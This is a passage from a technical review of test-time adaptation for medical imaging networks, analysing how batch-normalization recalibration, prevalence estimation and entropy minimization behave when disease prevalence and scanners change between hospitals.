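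But the two sets of patches differed in more than tumour share. The balanced patches were the test patches themselves, so the algorithms adapted to the same images they were tested on. The skewed patches came from 90 other slides, which could differ in staining, tissue and patients. The comparison supports only the researchers' conclusion that the two sets have different distributions. The 7.5 and 9.2 points combine the effects of balance and of seeing the test images.

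A reweighted version of DIP worked well in SCM II and could have helped separate these effects, but the researchers did not try it on Camelyon17. If it had recovered most of the lost accuracy using the skewed patches, the tumour share would be the likely cause of the loss.

Validation accuracy at the fourth hospital hardly changed between the two versions. Developers often check an adapted network on labelled patches from another hospital, and here such a check would have shown no problem with the skewed patches.

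### Recent pathology studies

Staining still affects the large pretrained networks increasingly used in pathology software. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) reports that these networks averaged 94.0% balanced accuracy on patches with standardized colours and 86.9% on patches without. Averaging predictions over rotated and mirrored copies of each patch recovered only 0.3 points. The study shows that large networks still need some correction, but it did not test recalibration.

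Guichemerre, Karimian and colleagues (2026) considered the class balance of the target data in *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images*. When they applied networks trained on colon tissue to the lymph-node slides of Camelyon16 and Camelyon17, the networks classified most patches as cancer. Conventional adaptation often made this worse, because it trained the network on its own biased predictions.

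Guichemerre and colleagues' method finds any class that receives more than an equal share of the predictions, takes the most uncertain patches in that class, and trains the network to be less sure of them. In a set that really is 95% normal, however, the normal class would exceed an equal share even if every prediction were correct, so the method would push some uncertain normal patches towards a cancer diagnosis. They say that the equal share is not meant as an estimate of prevalence, and they limit the changes to uncertain patches. They also report better results than competing methods at several levels of imbalance. But because the method retrains the network, these results don't isolate the effect of new normalization statistics.

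Varying the tumour share is not difficult. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) describes an experiment that kept the source at five normal patches per tumour patch (17% tumour) and varied the target from that ratio to one normal patch per four tumour patches (80% tumour). The experiment was designed to estimate how far a network's confidence differs from its accuracy, and the network was not recalibrated.

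### An experiment that would isolate the effect

No published study seems to have recalibrated one frozen pathology network on target sets that differ only in their tumour share. Burns and Steinhardt did something similar with photographs, recalibrating on subsets of the classes, and the same design would work with Camelyon17:

1. Train a network on balanced patches from the source hospitals, setting aside some of their slides, and then fix its weights.
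2. Divide the test hospital's slides into two groups, one for recalibration and one for testing.
3. From the first group, draw sets of equal size with tumour shares of 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, using the same slides for each set as far as possible. Recalibrate the network separately on each set.
4. Test every version on the same balanced patches from the second group. Report sensitivity and specificity at the original threshold.
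5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the slides set aside from the source hospitals, where there is no change of hospital to correct.

Using separate slides for recalibration and testing would avoid the problem with the DIP comparison. The test hospital has only ten labelled slides, so a few with large tumours could dominate the result of a single split, and it would be important to repeat the experiment with different splits.

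The one-channel model gives a rough prediction of how tumour prevalence in the recalibration set affects accuracy. Suppose recalibrating on a balanced set gives 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity, in line with the average accuracy Eastwood and colleagues measured. The tumour and normal groups are then about two standard deviations apart. Recalibrating on a set with 5% tumour patches should raise sensitivity to 97% and lower specificity to 54%. Accuracy on balanced test patches would be about 76%, still far above the frozen network's 55.8%.

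The difference would be much more serious on a real slide. If 50 of 1,000 patches contained tumour, the network recalibrated on balanced patches would detect 42 of the 50 and raise 152 false alarms. The network recalibrated on patches with 5% tumour would detect about 49 and raise 437 false alarms. If measured specificity hardly differed between the two recalibrations, the one-channel model would predict this network's behaviour poorly.

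## Replacing only part of the statistics

A hospital can average the source statistics with its own, recalibrate only some layers or channels, or adjust the statistics only for images that differ a lot from the source. These compromises reduce the harm from a change in case mix, but they can leave part of the scanner difference uncorrected.

### Mixing old and new statistics

The simplest compromise is a weighted average. With a weight α between 0 and 1 on the source, the layer uses

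μ = αμS + (1 − α)μT

and treats the standard deviation or the variance in the same way. The model is frozen at α = 1 and fully recalibrated at α = 0.

Take the example with healthy patients around −2 and ill patients around +2, and suppose that 5% of the target's patients are ill and the scanner adds b to every value. On the original scale, the frozen model's threshold is −b and the recalibrated model's is −1.8. The mixed model's threshold is the weighted average of the two:

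threshold = α(−b) + (1 − α)(−1.8)

The first term is the remaining scanner error, and the second is the case-mix error that the new statistics introduce. Choosing α to halve the case-mix error therefore leaves half of the scanner's offset uncorrected.

| Weight on the source (α) | Specificity, same scanner | Sensitivity, same scanner | Share of any scanner offset that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.9% | >99.9% | 0% |
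| 0.5 | 86.4% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 99.4% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 96.6% | 98.5% | 90% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 100% |

Among 1,000 people, 50 of them ill, α = 0.5 reduces the false alarms from 400 to about 129. The frozen model raises 22.

Mixing the frozen and recalibrated statistics can work better than using either alone, but only if their threshold errors have opposite signs. Suppose the scanner lowers every value by 1. The frozen threshold is too high (+1) and the recalibrated one is too low (−1.8), while an equal mixture (α = 0.5) has an error of −0.4. The average of sensitivity and specificity is 97% for the mixture, 92% for the frozen model and 79% for the recalibrated one. If the scanner raises every value by 1 instead, both thresholds are too low. The mixture scores 86%, and the hospital would do better with the frozen model. The best weight depends on the scanner's offset and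 the prevalence, which are both unknown to the hospital.

For lesions, where most of the harm comes from the standard deviation, the effect of α is less gradual. In the earlier lesion channel, recalibrating on a batch with a 20% lesion share made the network miss every lesion. Averaging the means and variances with α = 0.5 puts lesions 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, below the cut-off of 3.4, so the network still misses all of them. With α = 0.7 they reach 3.7, and the network detects them again.

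Schneider and colleagues suggested mixing as a remedy for small batches, but there are reasons to mix besides noise. In *Test-time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* (You, Li and Zhao, 2021), full recalibration did worse than the frozen network even with batches of 200. On three benchmarks that each combine several image collections, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.9% on one and by about 2 points on the other two. The paper recommends α = 0.9 for classification and 0.7 for segmentation. In the one-channel example, a weight of 0.9 would correct only a tenth of a scanner's offset. Even so, for a segmentation network trained on video-game street scenes, mixing raised the score on real scenes from 28.4% to 43.9%.

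To find out what recalibration had damaged, You and colleagues trained new classifiers on the target features, using the target's labels. These made fewer errors on recalibrated features than on frozen ones, so recalibration had made the features more useful even though the old classifier did worse with them. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the new statistics and the old weights. A change in class mix could produce the same pattern, because a new classifier can set its threshold to fit where the recalibrated groups now lie. Their benchmarks do not vary the class mix on its own, so we can't separate the two explanations.

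Mixing is still used for medical images. *Multi-Scale Global-Instance Prompt Tuning for Continual Test-time Adaptation in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes it as common and uses it because a few target images give unreliable statistics. Other methods set the mixing weight automatically. For example, *DyNo* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases the weight on an estimate of how far the test images have moved from the source, and it beat six other methods on two medical segmentation tasks. It was designed to correct for differences in protocols and scanners. However, if such an estimate uses only means and variances, it cannot distinguish a change in patients from a change in scanner, so Hospitals A and B would get the same weight.

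*Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) divides each batch into groups with similar features and computes separate statistics for each group. This could help when one archive combines several scanners, but the groups might also separate healthy patients from ill ones. If they did, subtracting each group's mean in the one-channel example would centre both groups on the threshold. The method mixes in source statistics partly because a group may lack some of the classes. With α = 0.5, the group means would be −1 and +1 instead of −2 and +2 before rescaling, and sensitivity and specificity would both fall to 84%.

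### Deeper layers carry more disease signal

A single weight applies equally to every channel, but a change in prevalence shifts some channels much more than others. The shift in a channel's mean is proportional to the difference between its means for healthy and ill patients. Early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, which the two groups largely share. Deeper layers combine these into patterns that distinguish the groups, so a change in prevalence should affect those layers most.

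In the final layers, classes form tight clusters, which is why subtracting the mean of a one-class batch pushes so many images across the decision boundary. Vianna and colleagues point out that the classes still overlap in early layers. In those layers, one class's mean is close to the overall mean, so subtracting it instead changes little.

A new scanner often changes brightness, contrast or noise, which early layers pick up. If recalibrating those layers removes the difference, the deeper layers receive roughly the same inputs as in training, so their source statistics still apply. Recalibrating only the early layers could then correct for the scanner without losing much disease signal. This should work less well for a disease that alters texture or brightness over a large area, such as fatty liver, because early layers respond to those changes too.

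Burns and Steinhardt tested the effect of depth on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and other corruptions. They recalibrated a network with 37 batch-normalization layers on images from only some of the ten classes, but still let it choose among all ten. With a single class, accuracy fell below 50%. When they did not recalibrate the last 16 layers, accuracy stayed high even with a single class. Skipping the first layers instead did not help, so the layers' position mattered as well as their number.

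They found a similar pattern on TinyImageNet, although the first and last layers differed less on its corrupted version. They always took classes in the dataset's order, so each one-class result comes from the same class, and another class might give better or worse results.

Vianna and colleagues recalibrated the batch-normalization statistics of a ResNet-26 from the first layer up to a chosen depth. On clean CIFAR-10 batches containing only one class, recalibrating every layer lowered accuracy from 95.0% to about 20%. Accuracy fell slowly as the first layers were recalibrated and faster towards the end. On noisy images, stopping between the 8th and 15th layers gave much higher accuracy than keeping all the original statistics when every class was present, and often gave higher accuracy when some were missing. But a hospital without labels has no obvious way to choose where to stop.

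*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (September 2026) also links the harm from AdaBN to network depth. The average F1 score fell by 0.119 for ResNet-50, the deepest of the three networks, and by 0.060 for EfficientNet-B0, but did not fall for MobileNetV2. Across all 18 combinations of network and dataset pair, the harm tended to rise with the difference in class proportions (Spearman correlation 0.621, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly).

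This is weak evidence about depth, because the three networks differ in many other ways. The study also lists about 53 batch-normalization layers for ResNet-50, 30 for EfficientNet-B0 and 26 for MobileNetV2, but the standard EfficientNet-B0 has 49 and the standard MobileNetV2 has 52. MobileNetV2 therefore has nearly as many as ResNet-50, yet its average score rose slightly.

The link with class proportions is also less certain than a count of 18 results would suggest. The difference in proportions between two datasets is the same in both directions, so the six pairs provide only about three distinct values. The images are photographs of plants, and disease and camera may affect the layers differently in medical scans.

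### How Hybrid-TTN chooses channels

Recalibration also affects some channels in a layer more than others. Vianna and colleagues identified the 10% of channels in each layer that changed most, first using batches that contained all the classes and then using single-class batches. The two sets overlapped more in early layers than in late ones. Between a batch of aeroplanes and a batch of cats, the most affected channels differed throughout the network. This suggests that the channels worth protecting depend on which class dominates the batch.

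Their method, Hybrid-TTN, combines a rule about depth with a score for each channel. Before releasing the model, the developer runs labelled source images of one class at a time through the network. The score of a channel for class c is

(μS − μc)² + (σS − σc)²

where μc and σc are the channel's mean and standard deviation for that class alone. This is the squared Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions, a measure of how far the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example channel, with half the source patients ill, the score is 5.5 for each class. A channel that responds in exactly the same way to healthy and ill patients scores 0.

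At the target, the method works as follows:

1. Give every class the same weight and add up each channel's class scores.
2. In each layer, keep the source statistics for the highest-scoring channels and use target statistics for the others. The share of channels that keep their source statistics rises in a straight line, from 0% in the first batch-normalization layer to 100% in the last.
3. Run the target images through this partly recalibrated network and count how often it predicts each class.
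4. Weight the class scores by these predicted shares and choose the channels again.
5. Run the images through the network a second time and use these predictions as the result.

Full recalibration does the most harm to channels that respond to the most common classes in the batch. The second choice gives these channels the most protection. Hybrid-TTN needs no target labels and has no settings to tune, but the developer must compute the scores while the labelled source data are still available.

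One weakness is that the scores depend on each channel's scale. If one channel's values are ten times as large as another's, its score is 100 times as high, even if both distinguish the classes equally well. The method may therefore protect channels with large values instead of those with the most disease signal. Dividing each difference by the channel's source standard deviation would avoid this.

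### What each part of Hybrid-TTN contributes

Vianna and colleagues compared versions of the method on CIFAR-10 batches, each containing a single class. The table shows each version's change in accuracy relative to the frozen network, in percentage points.

| Version | Clean images | Most severe corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Full recalibration | −75.1 | −42.2 |
| Depth rule with randomly chosen channels | −21.9 | −14.1 |
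| Depth rule and channel scores, equal class weights | −14.1 | −1.3 |
| Hybrid-TTN, with predicted class weights | −8.0 | +3.8 |
| Same method with the true class weights | −7.8 | +8.1 |

On clean images, Hybrid-TTN avoided 67 of the 75 points that full recalibration lost. The depth rule with random channels accounts for 53 of those 67. Some of the 53 could come simply from recalibrating fewer channels. No version tested this by keeping the same number of source statistics spread evenly over the layers. Burns and Steinhardt found a contrast between the first and last layers, which suggests that depth matters.

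Knowing the true class mix made almost no difference on clean images but added 4.3 points under severe corruption, where the network's own predictions are less reliable. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it added 10.3 points.

Keeping source statistics also reduces the gain from recalibration when the class mix is not skewed. On severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images with all ten classes present, Hybrid-TTN gained 23.1 points, compared with 25.2 for full recalibration. On severely corrupted ImageNet photographs with 500 classes in the batch, it gained 7.1 points, compared with 10.7 for full recalibration. The tradeoff looks worthwhile on CIFAR-10, where Hybrid-TTN gained 19.1 points with half the classes missing and full recalibration gained only 9.0.

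### Hybrid-TTN on fatty liver

On the ultrasound images from the second hospital, Hybrid-TTN changed the frozen network's accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points.

| Fatty livers in the batch | No added noise | Noise level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (natural mix) | +0.9 | −2.2 | +3.5 | +6.7 | +10.5 |
| 50% | +8.2 | +9.1 | +5.8 | +8.8 | +10.6 |
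| 0% | +29.0 | +41.1 | +19.4 | +6.0 | +5.4 |
| 100% | −21.4 | −25.0 | −11.4 | +2.1 | +10.0 |

Without added noise, Hybrid-TTN raised accuracy on all-healthy batches from the frozen network's 34.6% to 63.6%. It lowered accuracy on all-fatty batches from 96.6% to 75.2%, nearly as large a loss as from full recalibration. Unlike the fully recalibrated network, Hybrid-TTN still distinguished the two kinds of batch, classifying 36% of the healthy livers and 75% of the fatty ones as fatty. Its average accuracy over the two was 69.4%, compared with 65.6% for the frozen network.

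Some of the lost accuracy on fatty livers may come from correcting a real shift between the hospitals. The frozen network classified 48% of healthy livers as fatty at the original hospital and 65% at the second, so something about the new images made it more likely to classify a liver as fatty. Undoing that shift would raise accuracy on healthy livers and lower it on fatty ones. But Hybrid-TTN did more than undo the shift, since it recognized a smaller share of fatty livers than the 92% the frozen network had recognized at the original hospital.

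The gain on healthy livers probably comes more from a better threshold than from better features. If the frozen network's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, its two accuracies imply that a threshold halfway between the group means would classify about 76% of a balanced set correctly. That is more than Hybrid-TTN's 69.4%, although the hospital would need some labelled scans to find the threshold.

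Vianna and colleagues also ranked six options, including the frozen network, for every combination of class mix and noise. On ultrasound, Hybrid-TTN had the best median rank, 1.5, compared with 5.0 for the frozen network. But median ranks do not show how much worse one option performs than another. At a clinic where everyone has the disease, 21 extra missed cases in every 100 would matter more than a good rank elsewhere.

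### Correcting each image separately

Instance-aware batch normalization avoids using other patients' scans. In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) designed the layer to start from the source mean and compare it with the image's own mean. In a feature map with L positions, they expect chance alone to make an image's mean vary with a standard deviation of σS/√L. The layer ignores a difference of up to four times that amount. If the difference is larger, the layer moves the source mean toward the image's own mean by the excess. It treats the variance the same way.

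The new layer would be instance normalization if the margin were zero and a frozen model if the margin were infinitely wide. The networks were trained with this layer in place of batch normalization, so a hospital could not simply switch it on in an existing model.

The layer processes one image at a time, so prevalence cannot affect a patient's score. Gong and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10-C in an order where images of the same class tended to arrive together, as patients with the same condition might at a specialist clinic. The error rate was 24.6% both in this order and in random order. Plain recalibration on batches of 64 had an error rate of 21.6% in random order but 73.4% when images of the same class tended to arrive together. The frozen network had an error rate of 42.3%.

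These streams contained equal numbers of every class overall, so they do not represent a hospital whose patients always differ from the source's. A later test in *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) comes closer. Park, Yang and colleagues trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class was 100 times as common as its rarest, then tested the networks on corrupted images with different class mixes.

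| Class mix in the test set | Frozen | Plain recalibration | Instance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the source | 56.8% | 78.6% | 76.2% |
| Balanced | 44.7% | 53.2% | 62.2% |
| Reverse of the source | 33.9% | 25.2% | 49.7% |

As the class mix moved away from the source's, plain recalibration went from scoring 22 points above the frozen network to 9 points below it. The instance-aware layer's gain shrank only from 19 points to 16. On ImageNet-C, however, the instance-aware layer scored just 1 point higher than plain recalibration at the most reversed mix.

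Park and colleagues conclude that the layer may not be enough to handle a severe change in class mix. Adding their own method, which adjusts the final classifier to an estimate of the class mix, raised the result from 49.7% to 71.6%. They also found the layer very sensitive to the width of its margin, whereas Gong and colleagues used the same width throughout and reported little sensitivity.

Neither group tested the layer on medical scans, and it does not solve the problem of lesion burden. If the lesion channel has 32 × 32 positions and lesions fill 20% of a patient's image, the image's mean and variance are so far from the source's that the margin hardly matters. The lesions end up 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.0 under instance normalization and well below the source cut-off of 3.4. A network trained with these layers can learn to compensate for some of this,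 but how much is unknown.

### Balancing the statistics by predicted class

The full method in *NOTE* also updates the stored statistics, using a memory of 64 images sampled from the whole stream so far. When the memory is full, a new image from an under-represented class replaces one from the most common class. The true classes are unknown, so the method uses the network's predictions. With ordinary batch normalization, this memory alone gave error rates of 27.5% when similar images arrived together and 25.8% when images arrived in random order.

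Choosing images for the memory at random over time worked about as well as balancing it, with error rates of 20.5% and 21.1% respectively on the grouped stream when combined with the instance-aware layer. This makes sense because the whole stream was balanced. At a screening programme, a random memory would still hold almost only healthy images, so we can infer little from these results about how much balancing would help there. In one test by Park and colleagues with a reversed class mix, where the source images were computer renderings and the target images were photographs, the full method scored 49.4% and the frozen network 51.5%.

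*pFedBBN* (2025) keeps a separate mean and variance for each predicted class and weights the classes equally in the overall statistics. In the one-channel example with 5% prevalence and no scanner difference, if the frozen model supplies the predictions, averaging the two class means puts the threshold at about −0.26. This is far better than the −1.8 from plain recalibration, and specificity is 96%. The result would be worse if the scanner caused many wrong predictions.

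Equal weights are also wrong if the source was unbalanced. In the liver study, 84% of the source images showed disease. Statistics that give healthy and fatty livers equal weight would differ from the stored ones even if the patients and scanner had not changed. In a channel where the groups lie four standard deviations apart, the mean would be off by 1.4 standard deviations. Weighting the classes by their shares at the source would avoid this.

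### Matching percentiles

Quantile recalibration matches the whole distribution of each channel instead of replacing only some of its statistics. In *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025) use 10,000 training images to compute and store every percentile of each channel's values, from the 0th to the 100th. For each target batch, they compute the same percentiles and stretch or squeeze the values between them to match the source percentiles. The method also works with group and layer normalization.

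Under idealized conditions, quantile recalibration provably undoes any change that keeps the values in the same order. That would include a scanner that brightens dark areas more than light ones, which a gain and offset cannot correct. On moderately corrupted ImageNet-C photographs, ResNet-50 reached 54.4% accuracy with quantile recalibration, 53.1% with plain recalibration and 41.6% with the network frozen.

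The proof assumes that everything except the corruption stays the same. The main experiments used CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which keep the original class proportions, so they did not test the method when those proportions change.

In the one-channel example, matching percentiles would lower specificity to 53%, slightly worse than the 58% after plain recalibration. Half the source patients have values above the threshold of 0, so the method puts half of the target's patients there too, even if only 5% are ill. The false alarms would also look more convincing, because about 21% of healthy patients would end up above +2, the average for ill patients at the source, compared with 8% after plain recalibration.

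The choice of layers could add to this problem. Mehrbod and colleagues found that for vision transformers, a type of network without batch normalization, adapting only the upper half of the network worked better on ImageNet. They suggest this is because these networks carry some values past the corrected layers, which leaves early corrections incomplete. But if disease signal is strongest in the upper half, as it is in the convolutional networks above, adapting only that half could be a poor choice for a hospital with a different case mix, even if it works well on these benchmarks.

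Rare lesions would be especially difficult for quantile recalibration. At the source, lesions fill 2% of positions in the lesion channel, so every value in the top 1% comes from a lesion. If lesions fill only 0.02% of positions at the target, quantile recalibration still maps the top 1% of values to lesion-like values. In a 512 × 512 feature map, that is about 2,600 positions, of which only about 50 are lesion. Plain recalibration produced about four false positives in the same example.

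## Estimating local prevalence without labels

If a hospital knew what proportion of its patients had the disease, it could separate the effect of its case mix from the effect of its scanner. Several methods try to estimate this proportion from the network's own predictions on unlabelled scans. They work well when only the prevalence has changed, but a new scanner also changes the predictions, so the estimate can shift even when prevalence has not.

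### Correcting probabilities for a known prevalence

Suppose a network outputs a probability p(k|x) for each diagnosis k. If the prevalence of each diagnosis changes from πS(k) to πT(k), Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability

p′(k|x) = w(k)p(k|x) / Σ w(j)p(j|x), with w(k) = πT(k)/πS(k)

where the sum runs over all the diagnoses j. In words, we multiply each probability by the target prevalence divided by the source prevalence, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is called prior correction.

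The weights w(k) are the same as those used to reweight the source. When prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, they reduce a 90% probability of disease to 50%. With two diagnoses, the correction is equivalent to moving the decision threshold. It raises the threshold when disease is rare, whereas recalibration lowers it.

### Two ways to estimate the prevalence

Suppose a network trained on balanced data has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and it flags 270 of 1,000 patients at a new hospital. The share of patients it flags, f, consists of true positives and false alarms:

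f = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity)(1 − π)

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (f − 1 + specificity) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.27 − 0.20)/0.70 = 10%

So 90 of the flagged patients are ill and 180 are false alarms. With more than two diagnoses, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations. Their coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the network predicts each diagnosis for patients with each true diagnosis.

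In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proved that this estimate approaches the true prevalence as the samples grow. This holds even if the network's probabilities are badly wrong, provided the equations have a unique solution and the source contains every diagnosis found at the target. Their motivating example is a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. By January it flags 5% of patients, and they suspect the true figure is even higher, because a network trained when pneumonia was rare should underestimate its probability in uncertain cases.

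When disease is rare, a small error in the measured specificity can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the true prevalence in the example above is 0.5%, so the network flags 20.35% of patients. If the developer had measured the specificity as 81% instead of 80%, the estimate would be 1.9%, and if they had measured 79%, it would be −0.9%. A weak network makes this worse, because the formula divides by a smaller number. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) therefore pulls the estimate towards no change in prevalence, more strongly when there are few samples.

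Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the probabilities themselves instead of counting positive results. Their method is a form of expectation–maximization (EM), a standard technique for fitting a model when some of the data, here the diagnoses, are missing:

1. Start with the source prevalence.
2. Use it in the prior-correction formula to correct every target patient's original probability.
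3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate of the prevalence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example, a flagged patient has an 82% probability of disease at the source and an unflagged one has 11%. EM's prevalence estimates start at 50%, fall to 30%, 22%, 17% and 15%, and eventually settle at 10%. The two methods agree here because the network gives only two scores. When scores vary more finely, EM can use the extra information, but the probabilities must be reasonably accurate.

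Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three medical datasets of tabular measurements, not images. They trained small networks on balanced data and tested them on sets in which 20% of cases belonged to the rarer class.

| Dataset | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
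| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The estimates are good given that each network had only 100 training cases. The accuracy gains are less impressive, because always predicting the common class would have scored 80%, which is higher than any of the networks scored for diabetes or liver disorders.

### How a new scanner misleads the estimate

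Both estimators assume pure label shift, in which images within each class stay the same. A new scanner breaks this assumption, and the two-hospital example, in which only Hospital B has one, shows the result. The table gives the confusion-matrix estimates, calculated with the sensitivity and specificity measured at the source.

| | True prevalence | Estimate from frozen model | Estimate after recalibration |
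|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 10% | 10% | 41% |
| Hospital B | 50% | 18% | 50% |

The frozen model estimates prevalence correctly at Hospital A, and the recalibrated model does so at Hospital B. To know which estimate to trust, a hospital would need to know whether its scanner had changed the scores. It needs the prevalence to detect and correct such a change, but estimating the prevalence requires predictions free of scanner effects.

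A wrong prevalence estimate can also make the predictions worse. At Hospital B, the frozen model detects only 39% of ill patients. If the hospital applies prior correction using the 18% estimate, the threshold rises and the model detects only 20%.

Each correction depends on the other, so we could try alternating between them. We would guess a prevalence, reweight the source to match it, correct the target's mean and standard deviation, estimate the prevalence from the corrected scores, and repeat. At Hospital A, starting from 50%, the estimates are 41%, 32%, 25%, 19% and 15%, and they eventually settle at 10%. This works because the healthy and ill groups are four standard deviations apart, so we can infer their sizes from the shape of the distribution.

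When the groups are less separated, the estimate stays close to the initial guess. If they are only two standard deviations apart and the true prevalence is 10%, a guess of 20% gives an estimate of 19.9%, and a guess of 15% gives 15.1%. A real hospital could not detect differences that small. The procedure also requires the scanner to change every value by the same gain and offset.

The predictions may not even reveal a change. Lipton and colleagues test for a change in prevalence by comparing how often each diagnosis is predicted at the source and target, which is valid under pure label shift. But if prevalence is lower and the new scanner raises scores, the two effects can cancel out. Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, makes a similar point about comparing the images themselves. Even if a test finds no difference between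 two hospitals, there may be changes that offset each other.

### A change of hospital that looked like a change in prevalence

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a change of hospital can distort predicted class shares. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on tumour patches from one Camelyon17 hospital, applied it to patches from others, and then adapted it by entropy minimization, which TENT uses to make predictions more confident.

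| Trained at → applied at | True tumour share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 → Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 2 → Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

The network used group normalization, so it had no stored batch statistics to replace, and the fall to 15.0% came from the change of hospital alone. Its balanced accuracy at Hospital 5 was about 64%, which implies that it recognized about 29% of the tumour patches and 99% of the normal ones.

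A confusion-matrix estimate would have put tumour prevalence at Hospital 5 at 14%, less than a third of the true share. This estimate takes the balanced accuracy at Hospital 2, 98.9%, as both the sensitivity and the specificity. Hospital 5 could not have detected the error from the predicted shares alone.

Nielen and colleagues attribute the results to where the two classes lie in the network's feature space. At Hospital 5, more than half of the tumour patches crossed the decision boundary and merged with the normal ones. Entropy minimization then moved the merged patches further from the boundary as a single group, which drew in more tumour patches. At Hospital 4, where the skew was milder, the same procedure brought the predictions closer to the true share.

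Once a network predicts only one class, its predictions contain no information about prevalence. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the confusion-matrix formula divides by zero. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues use such a network as their example of one that can't be used to estimate class shares. A hospital should therefore estimate prevalence before this kind of adaptation.

### Whether equal class weights suit screening

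To prevent this collapse, Nielen and colleagues give each predicted class an equal total weight during entropy minimization. Their method, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), divides each image's contribution by the share of images with the same predicted class. If the network classifies 15% of patches as tumour and the rest as normal, each tumour patch counts 5.7 times as much as each normal patch. This makes sense on Camelyon17, where the true classes are balanced.

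In a screening programme, most of the extra weight could go to false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 10 of whom had cancer, the detector found 9 cancers and wrongly flagged about 50 healthy people. Equal class weights would give these roughly 59 people half the total weight, and training would make the network more confident that they were all ill. In an all-healthy batch, false alarms alone would get half the weight. DSBR does not force half the predictions to be positive, so the harm might be small, but only a test on such a batch could show this.

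The study's medical datasets differ in class balance. The second column shows the largest ratio of the most common class to the rarest at any one site, and the other columns show balanced accuracy for the ResNets.

| Dataset | Class ratio | Frozen | Entropy minimization | DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 patches | 1.0 | 87.4% | 87.9% | 96.5% |
| Tumour patches from four organs | 1.65 | 86.6% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
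| Mammograms | 5.15 | 59.4% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
| Brain tumour MRI | 28.3 | 42.9% | 44.3% | 44.0% |

DSBR gained most on the balanced dataset and least on the MRI dataset, which was the most unbalanced. The imbalance may not be the reason, because the MRI dataset was also the smallest, and Nielen and colleagues attribute the small gain to a poor starting network. The mammograms are closest to screening, but even a ratio of 5.15 leaves 16% of images in the smaller class.

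The DSBR paper also tests severe imbalance, but only on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C. With a vision transformer, DSBR raised balanced accuracy from 39.8% to 54.0%, compared with 45.7% for ordinary entropy minimization. This is encouraging, but 1,000 object classes are a poor substitute for a screening batch in which nearly everyone belongs to one class. The paper acknowledges that an imbalanced label shift can spoil the estimate of class shares on which DSBR relies.

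### Balancing normalization statistics by predicted class

The same problem affects methods such as *pFedBBN* that use predicted classes to balance the normalization statistics. In the one-channel example, such a method moves the threshold to the average of the two predicted groups' means. We can then repeat this step with the new predictions. The table compares Hospital B with a batch of healthy patients scanned on the source's scanner.

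| Rounds of balancing | Sensitivity at Hospital B | Specificity in the all-healthy batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 39% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 81% | 88% |
| 2 | 95% | 76% |

Each round corrects more of the scanner difference at Hospital B but worsens results on the all-healthy batch, where the method splits one healthy group in two and treats the upper part as ill. With further rounds, specificity falls to 50%, the same as after plain recalibration. A hospital that did not know its prevalence could not tell when to stop.

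*DELTA* (Zhao, Chen and Xia, 2023) keeps the normalization statistics separate from the class weights and computes them as a running average over all the batches so far. On CIFAR-100-C, ordinary recalibration raised accuracy from 53.5% to 64.3% when images arrived in random order, but lowered it to 27.3% when images of the same class tended to arrive together. With the running average, accuracy was 64.8% in random order and 63.5% when classes were grouped. Like the memory in *NOTE*, the running average worked only because the stream as a whole was balanced.

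During entropy minimization, DELTA's other part gives more weight to images from classes the network rarely predicts. To show why this could help, Zhao and colleagues added noise to a test set with 100 images in each class. The gap between the most and least often predicted classes grew from 46 images to 956, although the true class shares were still equal. As at Hospital 5, the predicted shares reflected image quality rather than how common each class was.

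The reweighting raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.9% in random order and from 57.1% to 60.4% in grouped order. These gains are much smaller than the gain from stabilizing the statistics, and the true classes were balanced in both tests.

### Adjusting the classifier to estimated class shares

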